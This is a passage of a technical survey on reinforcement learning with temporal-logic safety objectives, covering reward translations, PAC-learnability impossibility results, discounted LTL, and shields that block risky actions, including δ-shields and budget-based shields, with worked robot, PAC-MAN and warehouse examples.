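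Hasanbeig and colleagues also report that their probabilities of satisfying the formula match PRISM's on one of the large grids and on a 3-by-3 grid. But these probabilities come from an optional calculation that estimates transition probabilities by counting transitions, then runs value iteration on the estimates. The match therefore confirms the model-based part of the program but gives little evidence about the policy that Q-learning finds.

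They claim that the learned policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The charger example contradicts this, because G F charger has only one set to visit, so each visit completes a round and earns the same reward as before. Bozkurt and colleagues also warn that the algorithm may miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. Ashok and colleagues report that Hahn and colleagues traced the problem to a fault that LCRL shares with the earlier Rabin method.

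### Paying once, or with two discount factors

Hahn and colleagues proposed a reward that does not depend on how often the run visits accepting states. As in the planning method of Kalagarla and colleagues, each visit has a small probability of ending the run. Ending the run this way gives a reward of 1. In the charger example, the expected reward is now 1 for the long route and 0.5 for the shortcut, equal to their probabilities of satisfying the formula.

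Q-learning is difficult to use here because, without a discount factor, its equations can again have several solutions, and its estimates may settle on a wrong one. An ordinary discount factor makes the solution unique but brings back the preference for frequent visits. With an ending probability of 0.01 per visit and a discount factor of 0.99, the long route is worth 0.09 and the shortcut 0.25.

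Bozkurt and colleagues solve this with two discount factors. In an accepting state the agent earns a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In every other state it earns nothing and discounts by γ, which has to be much closer to 1. A run that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, and time spent in other states barely lowers the return. With their values, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the long route has a value of about 0.991 and the shortcut 0.5, so the robot takes the long route.

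They prove that the value of every policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as both factors approach 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. When γ is above some threshold, the policy with the highest value also has the highest probability, but the threshold depends on the unknown MDP. If the long route passed a charger only every 10,000 steps, its value under the same two factors would be 0.087, and the robot would take the shortcut again. A user who does not know the transition probabilities can't tell whether γ is large enough, and later impossibility results show that no algorithm removes this difficulty for LTL in general.

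In the first experiment, a robot on a grid of 20 cells had to reach and stay in one of two kinds of safe state without ever entering an unsafe one. It moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. After 100,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, it had learned to avoid a shortcut with a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe state, and its policy satisfied the formula with probability 1. The estimates were least accurate in two cells from which the best possible probability of satisfying the formula is 0.8, because each attempt from there either succeeds or fails completely.

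The second experiment used a version of the nursery task that Kalagarla and colleagues later solved with a known model. The grid had 20 cells, the automaton had 47 states, and the product had 940 states. The robot learned the task, but training again took 100,000 episodes, this time with up to 1,000 steps each, for a total of up to 100 million steps.

### Neural networks and many formulas

Basic Q-learning keeps a table with a separate value for every action in every state of the product, which is impractical for large or continuous state spaces. In 2019, Gao and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They kept the Rabin reward, so Bozkurt and colleagues raise the same objection to their method.

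More recent work also tries to avoid training a new policy for each formula. DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate presented in 2025, trains one policy for many tasks. It uses the Büchi automaton to break each formula into a sequence of conditions to reach or avoid, which the neural network takes as input. The policy can then attempt formulas that did not occur in training, including some about infinite runs. Its success rates come from experiments, and the convergence proofs for table-based Q-learning do not apply to neural networks.

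### The highest probability instead of a bound

None of these methods solves the constrained problem, despite the word "constrained" in LCRL's name. They maximize the probability of satisfying the formula, even if the owner would accept a lower one. On the icy road, an agent that learns to arrive without a crash will drive slowly on both stretches. It arrives safely with probability 0.98 and earns no points, although a policy within the owner's risk bound of 0.15 can earn 1.456. Adding the points to the automaton's reward would make the formula one more term with a fixed weight, which would bring back the earlier problems with penalties.

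These methods also don't limit the risk during training. In the experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues, the robot at first chose all its actions at random. On the original road, a robot that chooses its speed at random crashes in almost 10% of runs, or about 975 times in 10,000 episodes. The model-based algorithm of Fu and Topcu counts every unknown state as a success, so the agent heads for the states it has explored least, whether or not they are safe.

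## Which temporal properties can be learned at all, 2017 to 2025

The learning methods in the previous section depend on a number that the agent cannot learn from experience, such as a horizon, the smallest transition probability or a discount factor close enough to 1. From 2017 on, several papers showed that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For most LTL formulas, an algorithm that knows nothing about the transition probabilities cannot guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed number of samples.

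### A risk that jumps from 0 to 1

The parked robot in the previous section illustrates the difficulty. If a truck hits it with probability h in each step, its risk of eventually being hit is 0 when h is 0 and 1 for every positive h, even 10⁻⁹. A long record without accidents is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because with h = 10⁻⁹ the robot would survive a million steps with probability 0.999.

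Discounted reward has no such jump. If the robot earns 1 point per step until a truck hits it, and the discount factor is 0.99, its expected discounted total is 100 when h is 0 and 99.99 when h is 10⁻⁶. More generally, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of an MDP is nearly optimal in the MDP itself. This result, called the simulation lemma, is a large part of why PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward.

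Littman, Topcu and colleagues pointed out in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) that LTL has no counterpart to this lemma. In their example, an agent must stay in a good state forever and can choose between two actions, each of which keeps it there with some probability. If exactly one of these probabilities is 1, the agent should always choose that action. If both are below 1, even by a billionth, the agent is certain to fail whatever it does. The agent would therefore have to know the probabilities exactly to choose correctly.

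The jump occurs when an impossible transition becomes possible, but risk can also change steeply without this. In each step, the broken-down robot from earlier meets a truck or a recovery vehicle with probability 0.0001 each, so its risk is 0.5. If the recovery vehicle actually comes with probability 0.0003, the risk is only 0.25.

### Two worlds that look the same

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. The number of samples may depend on the formula, the numbers of states and actions, the permitted error ε and the failure probability δ, but not on the transition probabilities.

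The proof uses two MDPs, worlds A and B. In both, a robot stands at a junction with a left gate and a right gate, and in each step it has to try one of them. The gate it tries opens with probability h, and otherwise the robot stays at the junction. In world A, the left gate leads to a depot and the right gate to a ditch. In world B, it is the other way round. The robot can never leave the depot or the ditch, and its task is to reach the depot.

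The robot leaves the junction with probability h whichever gate it tries, and any choice that leads to the depot in one world leads to the ditch in the other. A policy's success probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to 1. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 in A succeeds with probability 0.1 in B, so no policy is nearly optimal in both.

With probability (1 − h)ᴺ, no gate opens in N attempts. The robot then has no information about which world it is in, and in at least one of the two worlds it will pick a bad policy at least half the time. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it needs ½ · (1 − h)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

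N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − h).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 230 attempts if h = 0.01 and about 2.3 million if h = 10⁻⁶. It grows without limit as h approaches 0, and h is unknown to the robot. A simulator does not help, because the proof already allows the learner to try any action in any state any number of times.

The same two worlds rule out a guarantee both for "never enter the ditch" and for the constrained problem. A policy with a risk of at most 0.15 in world A has a risk of at least 0.85 in world B. No algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy that meets the bound in whichever world it is in within a number of attempts fixed in advance.

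To cover all other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has some infinite run on which no finite prefix decides whether the formula holds. The run repeats a pattern. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but after any finite number of repetitions a different continuation would violate it, or the reverse. For G F charger, the pattern is standing at a charger. The proof puts a charger at the junction, another behind one gate and none behind the other, so the robot has to choose the right gate as before.

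Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the junction problem, including Bozkurt and colleagues' method, which uses two discount factors. They varied h from 0.1 down to 0.001 and counted how many samples an algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90% of trials. The number rose steeply as h fell, so a user who does not know h cannot tell how long to train.

### Learning forever does not help

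A similar result holds for algorithms that never declare that they have finished. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers algorithms that output a new policy after every step, forever. Such an algorithm is PAC if, with high probability, at most N of its policies are not nearly optimal, where N may again depend on anything except the transition probabilities. The paper proves that no PAC algorithm of this kind exists for safety properties. Yang and colleagues, working at the same time, describe this as a weaker version of their own theorem. It covers fewer formulas, but its proof shows that the difficulty does not come from having to stop.

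Suppose someone claims to have an algorithm with N = 1,000,000 and 90% confidence. A robot can wait at the roadside or drive into a car park, which it can never leave. In world A, the roadside is safe, but a truck hits a robot in the car park with probability h per step. In world B, the car park is safe and the roadside has the same hazard. A policy that is nearly optimal in A must be very likely to stay at the roadside forever, but in B a truck will then almost certainly hit the robot, so every policy is bad in at least one world.

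Now let h be 5 × 10⁻⁸. In either world, the first 2,000,001 steps pass without a truck with probability above 0.9, and the algorithm then receives the same observations as in a world with no trucks. For the claim to be true, on such observations, there must be a probability of at least 0.8 that at most a million of the algorithm's policies are bad in A, and likewise for B. But each of the 2,000,001 policies is bad in A or in B, so these two events can't happen together, and their probabilities can't add up to 1.6.

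Alur and colleagues also explain why the reward methods in the previous section need a discount factor that depends on the unknown MDP. They prove that no discounted reward can represent "eventually reach the depot" for every set of transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the entire history. For any fixed reward and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the route that is certain to reach the depot so slow that a quick route that sometimes fails earns more.

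### Which requirements remain learnable

| Requirement | PAC-learnable in every MDP? |
|---|---|
| Do not crash in the first 100 steps | Yes |
| Reach the depot within 20 steps without a crash | Yes |
| Never crash | No |
| Eventually reach the depot | No |
| After every visit to the charger, return within 20 steps | No |
| Visit the charger again and again | No |

Finitary formulas are learnable because they reduce to earning a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist. A deadline helps with learnability only if it applies to the whole requirement. In the fifth row, each return has a deadline, but the robot has to keep meeting such deadlines forever. Wen and colleagues used such deadlines to turn a liveness formula into a safety formula. This helped in their game, which had no probabilities, but it would not make the formula PAC-learnable here.

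"Never crash" is not learnable even though a monitor can detect every violation, because no record without crashes proves that one will never happen.

The theorem concerns a single algorithm that must work in every MDP. On the road with two stretches, every run ends within two steps, so the first two steps determine whether the robot ever crashes. If the agent knows this limit, it can learn a policy for "never crash" with a PAC guarantee. The theorem applies to robots that may run indefinitely, or for a time that nobody can bound in advance.

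### Shortening or discounting the requirement

One response is to require safety only for the first T steps, as Chen and colleagues do. The parked robot's risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1,000h, so a small error in h causes only a small error in the risk. But the robot has no guarantee after step 1,000. Formulas about infinite runs also lose their meaning. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) notes that in the most common temporal logic for finite runs, "again and again" and "eventually forever" both mean only that something holds at the last step.

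Littman and colleagues proposed a softer limit called geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. If "always safe" expires with probability 0.001 per step, the parked robot satisfies it with probability 1 when h is 0 and 0.999 when h is 10⁻⁶, so the probability no longer jumps.

Discounted LTL, which Alur and colleagues studied for reinforcement learning in 2023, gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of only classifying it as satisfying or violating the property. With a discount factor λ, "never crash" scores 1 − λⁿ if the first crash occurs at step n, and 1 if there is no crash. "Eventually reach the depot" scores λⁿ if the robot first gets there at step n. The agent maximizes the expected score.

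This makes a PAC guarantee possible because late events hardly affect the score. With λ = 0.999, everything after step 4,603 can change the score by at most 0.01, so the algorithm can ignore the rest of the run and solve a fixed-horizon problem. But the construction in the proof adds the whole history of labels to the state, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the horizon. The proof shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but does not give a practical algorithm.

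If all operators share one discount factor, the score can be reproduced exactly with a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step based on its state and input. Standard algorithms for discounted reward then apply. If the factors differ, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory, and in 2023 it was still an open problem whether an optimal policy can always be computed, even for a known MDP.

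Like a discounted cost, the score cannot replace a bound on risk. With λ = 0.999, a robot that crashes in every run, but only at step 5,000, has a risk of 1 and scores 0.993. A robot that crashes at the start of 0.7% of runs and otherwise never crashes has a risk of 0.007 and the same expected score. Discounting can also make a contradiction partly achievable. No run satisfies "always stay in the yard and eventually leave it" in LTL, but with discounting at λ = 0.99, a robot that leaves after 69 steps scores about 0.5.

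### Telling the algorithm how long to wait

Another option is to keep the formula and give the algorithm some information about the MDP, but knowing which transitions are possible isn't enough. Suppose each gate at the junction can lead to either place. In world A, when the left gate opens, it leads to the depot 90% of the time and to the ditch 10% of the time, while the right gate has the opposite proportions. World B again swaps the gates. The same transitions are possible in both worlds, but the robot still learns nothing until a gate opens, which can take arbitrarily long.

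Brázdil et al. and Ashok et al. use the smallest positive transition probability, which limits this wait. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a more direct measure, the recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that set. The policy's recurrence time is the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The recurrence time T of an MDP is the largest recurrence time of any deterministic memoryless policy.

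Their algorithm follows the same plan as Fu and Topcu's, with the recurrence time in place of the horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum. Perez and colleagues also bound the number of steps at which the current policy is more than 9ε from the optimum. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this number is at most proportional to |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The bound does not limit how late those steps can occur.

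In one experiment, a robot on a small grid had to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula in the proof requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and the resulting policy was optimal in every run Perez and colleagues observed. But the guarantee was weak, since 6ε is 0.3. They suggest that far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

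The recurrence time does not remove the jump in risk. For the parked robot with ε = 0.05, T is about 30,000 steps if h = 10⁻⁴ and about 3 million if h = 10⁻⁶, but only a step or two if h = 0. An engineer who wrongly believes that trucks never come will therefore enter a T that is far too small, and the guarantee will not apply.

The smallest transition probability gives a bound on T, but the bound may be very large. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula of Perez and colleagues gives about 7 × 10¹¹ steps. This is a worst case, in which the run must pass through all ten states along a path with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

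### Learning in the limit

The impossibility theorems allow an algorithm that eventually finds an optimal policy but gives no guarantee of when. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) constructed one in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards*. They translate the formula into a reward and maximize the long-run average reward per step. Their construction answered two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open in 2021.

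The reward has to come from a reward machine, because a reward without memory can fail. Suppose a robot must visit a petrol station exactly once and then drive elsewhere forever. A robot that never visits the station but otherwise drives in the same way gets the same long-run average reward, although it violates the formula. A reward machine can record whether the visit has taken place.

If the possible transitions are known, the machine selects accepting end components of the product in which each state has only one permitted action, so an agent following these actions is certain to satisfy the formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it follows them, and 0 on every step after it deviates. A run's average reward is therefore 1 if the agent eventually settles into such a component and 0 otherwise, and the maximum expected average reward equals the maximum probability of satisfying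 the formula.

This solves the earlier problem of the long route and the shortcut, because how often the robot reaches a charger no longer matters. On the long route, the robot passes a charger only every tenth step, but it earns 1 point on every step of the loop, for an average of 1. The shortcut ends in a ditch half the time, so its expected average is 0.5.

If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records each transition that occurs and updates its list of components. A newly discovered transition can restore the reward after an earlier deviation. Reward lost during this discovery phase does not affect the long-run average. However, the machine must store which of all possible transitions have occurred, so its size is exponential.

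To maximize the average reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the failure probability is 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The proof shows that from some round on, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. But the data do not show whether the algorithm has reached that round, and the current policy may still be arbitrarily bad. The result therefore gives no usable bound for deciding whether to deploy that policy.

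### When the safety model is given

The impossibility theorems concern agents that must learn the transition probabilities. The method of Junges and colleagues and the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues receive the safety-relevant probabilities in advance, so the theorems do not apply to them. The agent then only has to learn about costs or rewards, and PAC algorithms exist for this if the reward is discounted.

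The jump in risk remains, however, because it comes from the MDP and not from the learning algorithm. Suppose the robot can wait at the roadside forever or drive to a depot, with a 0.1 probability of crashing on the way. In the model, a truck can never hit a waiting robot, but the true probability is 10⁻⁶ per step. A model checker will correctly calculate from this model that waiting has a risk of 0. If the robot therefore waits forever, a truck will eventually hit it with probability 1, compared with a risk of 0.1 for driving.

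The engineer's most important task is therefore to establish which transitions are impossible. If a solid barrier keeps all traffic out of the depot, the robot can stay there indefinitely without adding to its crash risk. If the robot also always reaches the depot within 20 steps, an error of at most 0.001 in each step's crash probability changes its total crash risk by at most 0.02.

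## Shields that judge one action at a time, from 2018

An engineer who knows which transitions are impossible can protect a learning agent without knowing any probabilities. A program computes the set of states from which the agent can certainly avoid every bad state, and a shield blocks each action that might leave this set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) applied this idea to learning agents. From 2018 on, other researchers built shields that tolerate a small risk. These are much more useful when some risk is unavoidable, but they do not bound the total risk of a run.

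### A game against the environment

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues needs only a coarse model, which they call an abstraction, that lists what can happen after each action without giving probabilities. The abstraction must include every event that can happen in reality, though it may also include some that never do.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent must learn to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in an unknown way.

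The program finds the safe actions by treating the problem as a game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the flows within these limits and the controller chooses the valve setting. The winning region is the set of situations from which the controller can satisfy the safety formula forever, whatever the opponent does. For an MDP, it is the set of states with a minimal risk of 0, which the graph analysis described earlier finds. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the time needed to find the winning region grows only linearly with the size of the game.

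The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds 3 litres, because the tank could be empty three seconds later.

If the tank behaves in a way the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the shield stops blocking actions. Alshiekh and colleagues define the game this way because the controller only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. An engineer who relies on such a shield should add an alarm for this event.

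### Why local blocking is enough when no failure is tolerated

The shield allows an action if every possible next state lies in the winning region. Each state in the region has at least one such action, so the agent can always continue and never reaches a bad state. This is true however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so the agent is safe from the first step of training.

The shield also blocks no more than necessary. A blocked action has some chance of leading to a state from which every policy risks a violation. Any policy that might take this action therefore has a positive risk, so the shield leaves every zero-risk policy unchanged. As with permissive policies in games without probabilities, allowing one safe action never makes another unsafe.

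This second property depends on the quality of the abstraction. If the abstraction includes events that never happen, the shield remains safe but may block harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that the shield interferes no more than necessary for one that must work in every MDP the abstraction covers.

On the robot's original road, slow driving never causes a crash, so both stretches belong to the winning region. Fast driving could take the robot out of that region, so the shield forbids it on both stretches, and the robot earns nothing. The shield would forbid fast driving even if the crash probability were one in a billion. On the icy road, neither stretch has a minimal risk of 0, so no such shield exists.

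### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces unsafe ones.

Könighofer and colleagues note that several common learning algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes preemptive shields easy to add. Adding them to other algorithms can be difficult. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns, but it can disrupt learning. If the robot proposes fast driving and the shield substitutes slow driving, the reward comes from slow driving, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting it to the action that was carried out.

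Alshiekh and colleagues also consider giving the rejected proposal either a penalty or the same reward as the replacement. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

They tested these variants in several simulations. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. On a 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never reached the top score, while a shielded agent did. In a third test, a deep Q-network learned to drive a car around a block. The car's position and heading vary continuously, but the shield only tracked which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and it took two seconds to compute.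 The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds only if the learner also observes the shield's internal state and the rule for replacing actions doesn't change over time.

### Comparing an action with the safest alternative

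Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, wanted shields for situations where every action carries some risk. The final version of their paper appeared in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Their δ-shield uses the minimal risk β introduced earlier. For each action a in state s, let

β(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′)

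be the risk if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

δ · β(s, a) ≤ β(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent never runs out of choices.

The icy road gives these values:

| Stretch | Risk after driving slowly | Risk after driving fast | Ratio |
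|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.0199 | 0.109 | 0.18 |
| s1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

With δ = 0.15, the robot may drive fast on s0 but not on s1, and its highest possible risk is 0.109, within the owner's bound of 0.15. With δ = 0.05, it may drive fast on both, and its risk can reach 0.19, which exceeds the bound. The shield's definition does not include the bound, so the owner can only find a suitable δ by trying values and checking the resulting model.

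The shield also becomes stricter as slow driving becomes safer. If slow driving causes a crash with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratios fall to about 0.02 and 0.01, and a shield with δ = 0.15 forbids fast driving everywhere. If the probability is 0.05, the ratios rise to 0.67 and 0.5, and the same shield allows fast driving everywhere. Jansen and colleagues intended the shield to adapt this way, because a fixed limit could block every action in a dangerous state.

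### PAC-MAN and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full model of one of their mazes has about 10⁵⁰ states, far too many for a model checker. They reduced the problem in several steps:

- They left out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger. This reduced the model to about 10¹² states.
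- They estimated how ghosts move from observations in small mazes. The estimates depend only on roughly where the player is, such as near or far, so they carry over to larger mazes.
- They calculated the risk over the next ten steps only, separately for each situation, and ignored ghosts too far away to reach the player in that time.
- They calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results.

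The last step can underestimate the danger. Suppose the player stands in a corridor between two ghosts. The player could escape either ghost if it were the only one, so each separate risk is low, but running from one leads straight to the other.

The player earned 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 when caught. The table gives average scores and the share of games won over 300 training games.

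| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | 584 s | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two | 1,072 s | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three | 3,681 s | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four | 19,941 s | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a great deal, but even a single ghost caught the player in 16% of games. In the largest maze, the player survived long enough to collect many more dots but never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

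In their second test, a forklift robot collected packages in a warehouse and had to avoid other forklifts. Most of the danger was near the exit, so they shielded only the crossings closest to it. Without a shield, the robot delivered all packages in 16% of runs. It did so in 31% of runs with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference.

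When the agent stopped making progress, the program temporarily lowered δ to allow more actions. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it relaxes the safety requirement exactly when that requirement hinders the task.

### Computing the shield during the run

The shield for the largest maze took five and a half hours to compute on a single processor core, with about 270,000 model-checking runs averaging 0.07 seconds each. Most of those runs checked situations that do not come up in a given game. An online shield avoids this work. According to the summary in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), Könighofer and colleagues' method evaluates actions during execution, looking a limited number of steps ahead, instead of computing the shield for every state and action in advance.

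This saves preparation time, but each calculation has to finish before the agent's next decision, and a longer lookahead takes more time. A short lookahead can detect a danger too late to avoid it. Suppose a robot can turn onto a one-way road that ends at a cliff 12 steps later. A shield with a ten-step lookahead assigns no risk to the turn. Two steps down the road, every action has a risk of 1, and the shield can no longer prevent the fall. The precomputed PAC-MAN shield has the same weakness because it also covers only ten steps.

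A limited horizon has advantages besides speed. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield without a horizon may have to be almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk, because small risks add up over an endless run. They suggest using the mission's length or the expected battery life as the horizon. Errors in the estimated probabilities also have less time to add up over a limited horizon. However, if the program restarts the ten-step window at every decision, the risk over the whole mission can be high even when the risk in each window is low.

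### Local tolerances add up

The original road, with its bound of 0.15, shows a limitation of local rules. The minimal risk there is 0, so the δ-shield allows fast driving only if δ · 0.1 ≤ 0. No positive δ satisfies this, so the δ-shield behaves exactly like a shield for certain safety. It would still block fast driving if the owner accepted a risk of 0.2, even though no policy on this road exceeds that risk.

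An additive shield allows an action if it raises the minimal risk by at most a fixed tolerance ε, that is, if β(s, a) − β(s) ≤ ε. Driving fast raises the minimal risk by 0.1 on either stretch. The shield therefore allows it on both stretches if the tolerance is 0.1, in which case the total risk can reach 0.19, and on neither if the tolerance is lower. No tolerance makes the shield allow driving fast exactly once, as the owner wants.

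The tolerance ε limits how much each decision adds to the risk, so after n decisions the total risk can exceed the minimum by up to n · ε. Dividing the permitted excess by the number of decisions would keep the total within the bound, but for the robot this gives a tolerance of 0.075, which again rules out fast driving.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation highly likely, even if the shield allows each one. They suggest a stricter rule that allows an action only if the risk is below a fixed limit, assuming the worst possible behaviour afterwards. The table compares the rules on the original road.

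| Rule | Fast on s0 | Fast on s1 | Highest risk | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| δ-shield, any δ above 0 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Additive, tolerance below 0.1 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Additive, tolerance 0.1 or more | yes | yes | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Worst case afterwards, limit 0.15 | no | yes | 0.1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule meets the bound and still earns a point. But with a limit of 0.05, it blocks both actions in s0 because the robot might drive fast later, even though always driving slowly carries no risk. Jansen and colleagues mention this problem and expect the rule to be too restrictive for many agents.

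Heck and colleagues tested the additive shield on four simulated problems, each with three agents and three risk bounds. The shielded agent exceeded the bound in 12 of the 36 cases. In a power-management problem, one agent failed with probability 0.479 both with and without the shield, although the strictest bound was 0.01. Heck and colleagues also prove that for every δ and every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield lets the agent exceed the bound.

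Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the underlying choice with an agent that makes four decisions in a row. Each time, it can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1, and the bound on the total risk is 0.1. If the shield allows the risky action whenever the agent could still act safely afterwards, the agent can take it four times, with a total risk of 0.34. To keep the bound, the shield needs a memory of whether the agent has already taken the risky action. Even with that memory, no shield can always keep such a bound and leave every safe policy unchanged.

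## Shields that bound the total probability of failure, 2025 and 2026

To bound the total probability of failure, a shield has to keep a record of the run so far, because a rule applied to each action separately doesn't account for how much of its permitted risk the agent has already used. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues record a single number, the risk that the agent may still take, and let the agent decide how to divide it among the states it might reach next. Heck and colleagues record the agent's past choices instead, so their shields work with any agent. Both groups assume that the transition probabilities relevant to safety are known.

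### A violation budget for every state

In the first approach, each state s comes with a violation budget q, and a run starts with q equal to the risk bound p. At each step, the agent chooses a probability v(a) for every action a and assigns a budget α(s′) to every state s′. The shield accepts only choices that meet two conditions:

1. The average budget after the step is at most the current one: Σₐ v(a) Σ P(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q, where the inner sum runs over the next states s′.
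2. No state gets less than its minimal risk: α(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β is a precomputed upper bound on the minimal risk.

A bad state has a minimal risk of 1, so its budget is always 1. After a random transition to the next state s′, the agent continues with the budget α(s′).

On the original road, the robot starts with a budget of 0.15. If it drives fast on s0, the first condition becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α(s1) ≤ 0.15,

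which leaves at most 0.056 for s1. Driving fast on s1 would need a budget of 0.1, so the robot can do so only with probability 0.056/0.1, or about 0.56. Its expected reward is 1 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 1.5, the optimum that linear programming found.

The budget falls from 0.15 to 0.056 even though the robot has not crashed, because the risk of a crash on s0 counts against the budget. Some other methods give the agent a cost allowance and subtract costs only as they occur. A crash costs 1, so a method that keeps every run within an allowance of 0.15 must forbid fast driving. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) illustrates this with an agent whose expected cost must not exceed 0.5 and that can take an action with cost 1 and reward 1. The best policy takes the action half the time, but a limit on the cost of each run rules out that policy.

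### Safety and optimality

The safety theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues states that every memoryless policy in the MDP with budgets has a risk of at most p. The proof shows by induction that, from a state with budget q, the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most q. This holds for n = 0 because a bad state has a budget of 1. If it holds for n steps, the probability of failure within n + 1 steps is at most the average budget after the first step, which the first condition keeps at or below q. The proof relies only on the two conditions, not on how the agent chooses actions, so it also covers an agent that is still learning.

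A policy that is memoryless in the MDP with budgets can depend on history in the original MDP, because the budget serves as memory. In the earlier example with repeated laps, the best policy had to count laps. With budgets, the robot needs no separate lap counter, because it drives fast when its budget is 0.15, slowly when it is 0, and randomizes between the two when it is 0.056.

By the optimality theorem, if β is exactly the minimal risk, the best policy within the shield achieves as much reward as any policy that meets the bound, including history-dependent ones. The agent can match a given safe policy by assigning each next state the probability of failure from that state under that policy, since these values satisfy both conditions. An optimal agent never needs to randomize over more than two actions at a time, because the budget adds only one linear constraint on the action probabilities.

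In practice, β is an upper bound from interval iteration or another sound method. The safety theorem still holds, and if some policy has a risk strictly below p, the achievable reward approaches the optimum as the upper bound approaches the true minimal risk. On the icy road with p = 0.0199, driving slowly twice meets the limit exactly, but if the program computes an upper bound of 0.02, the shield has no valid starting budget.

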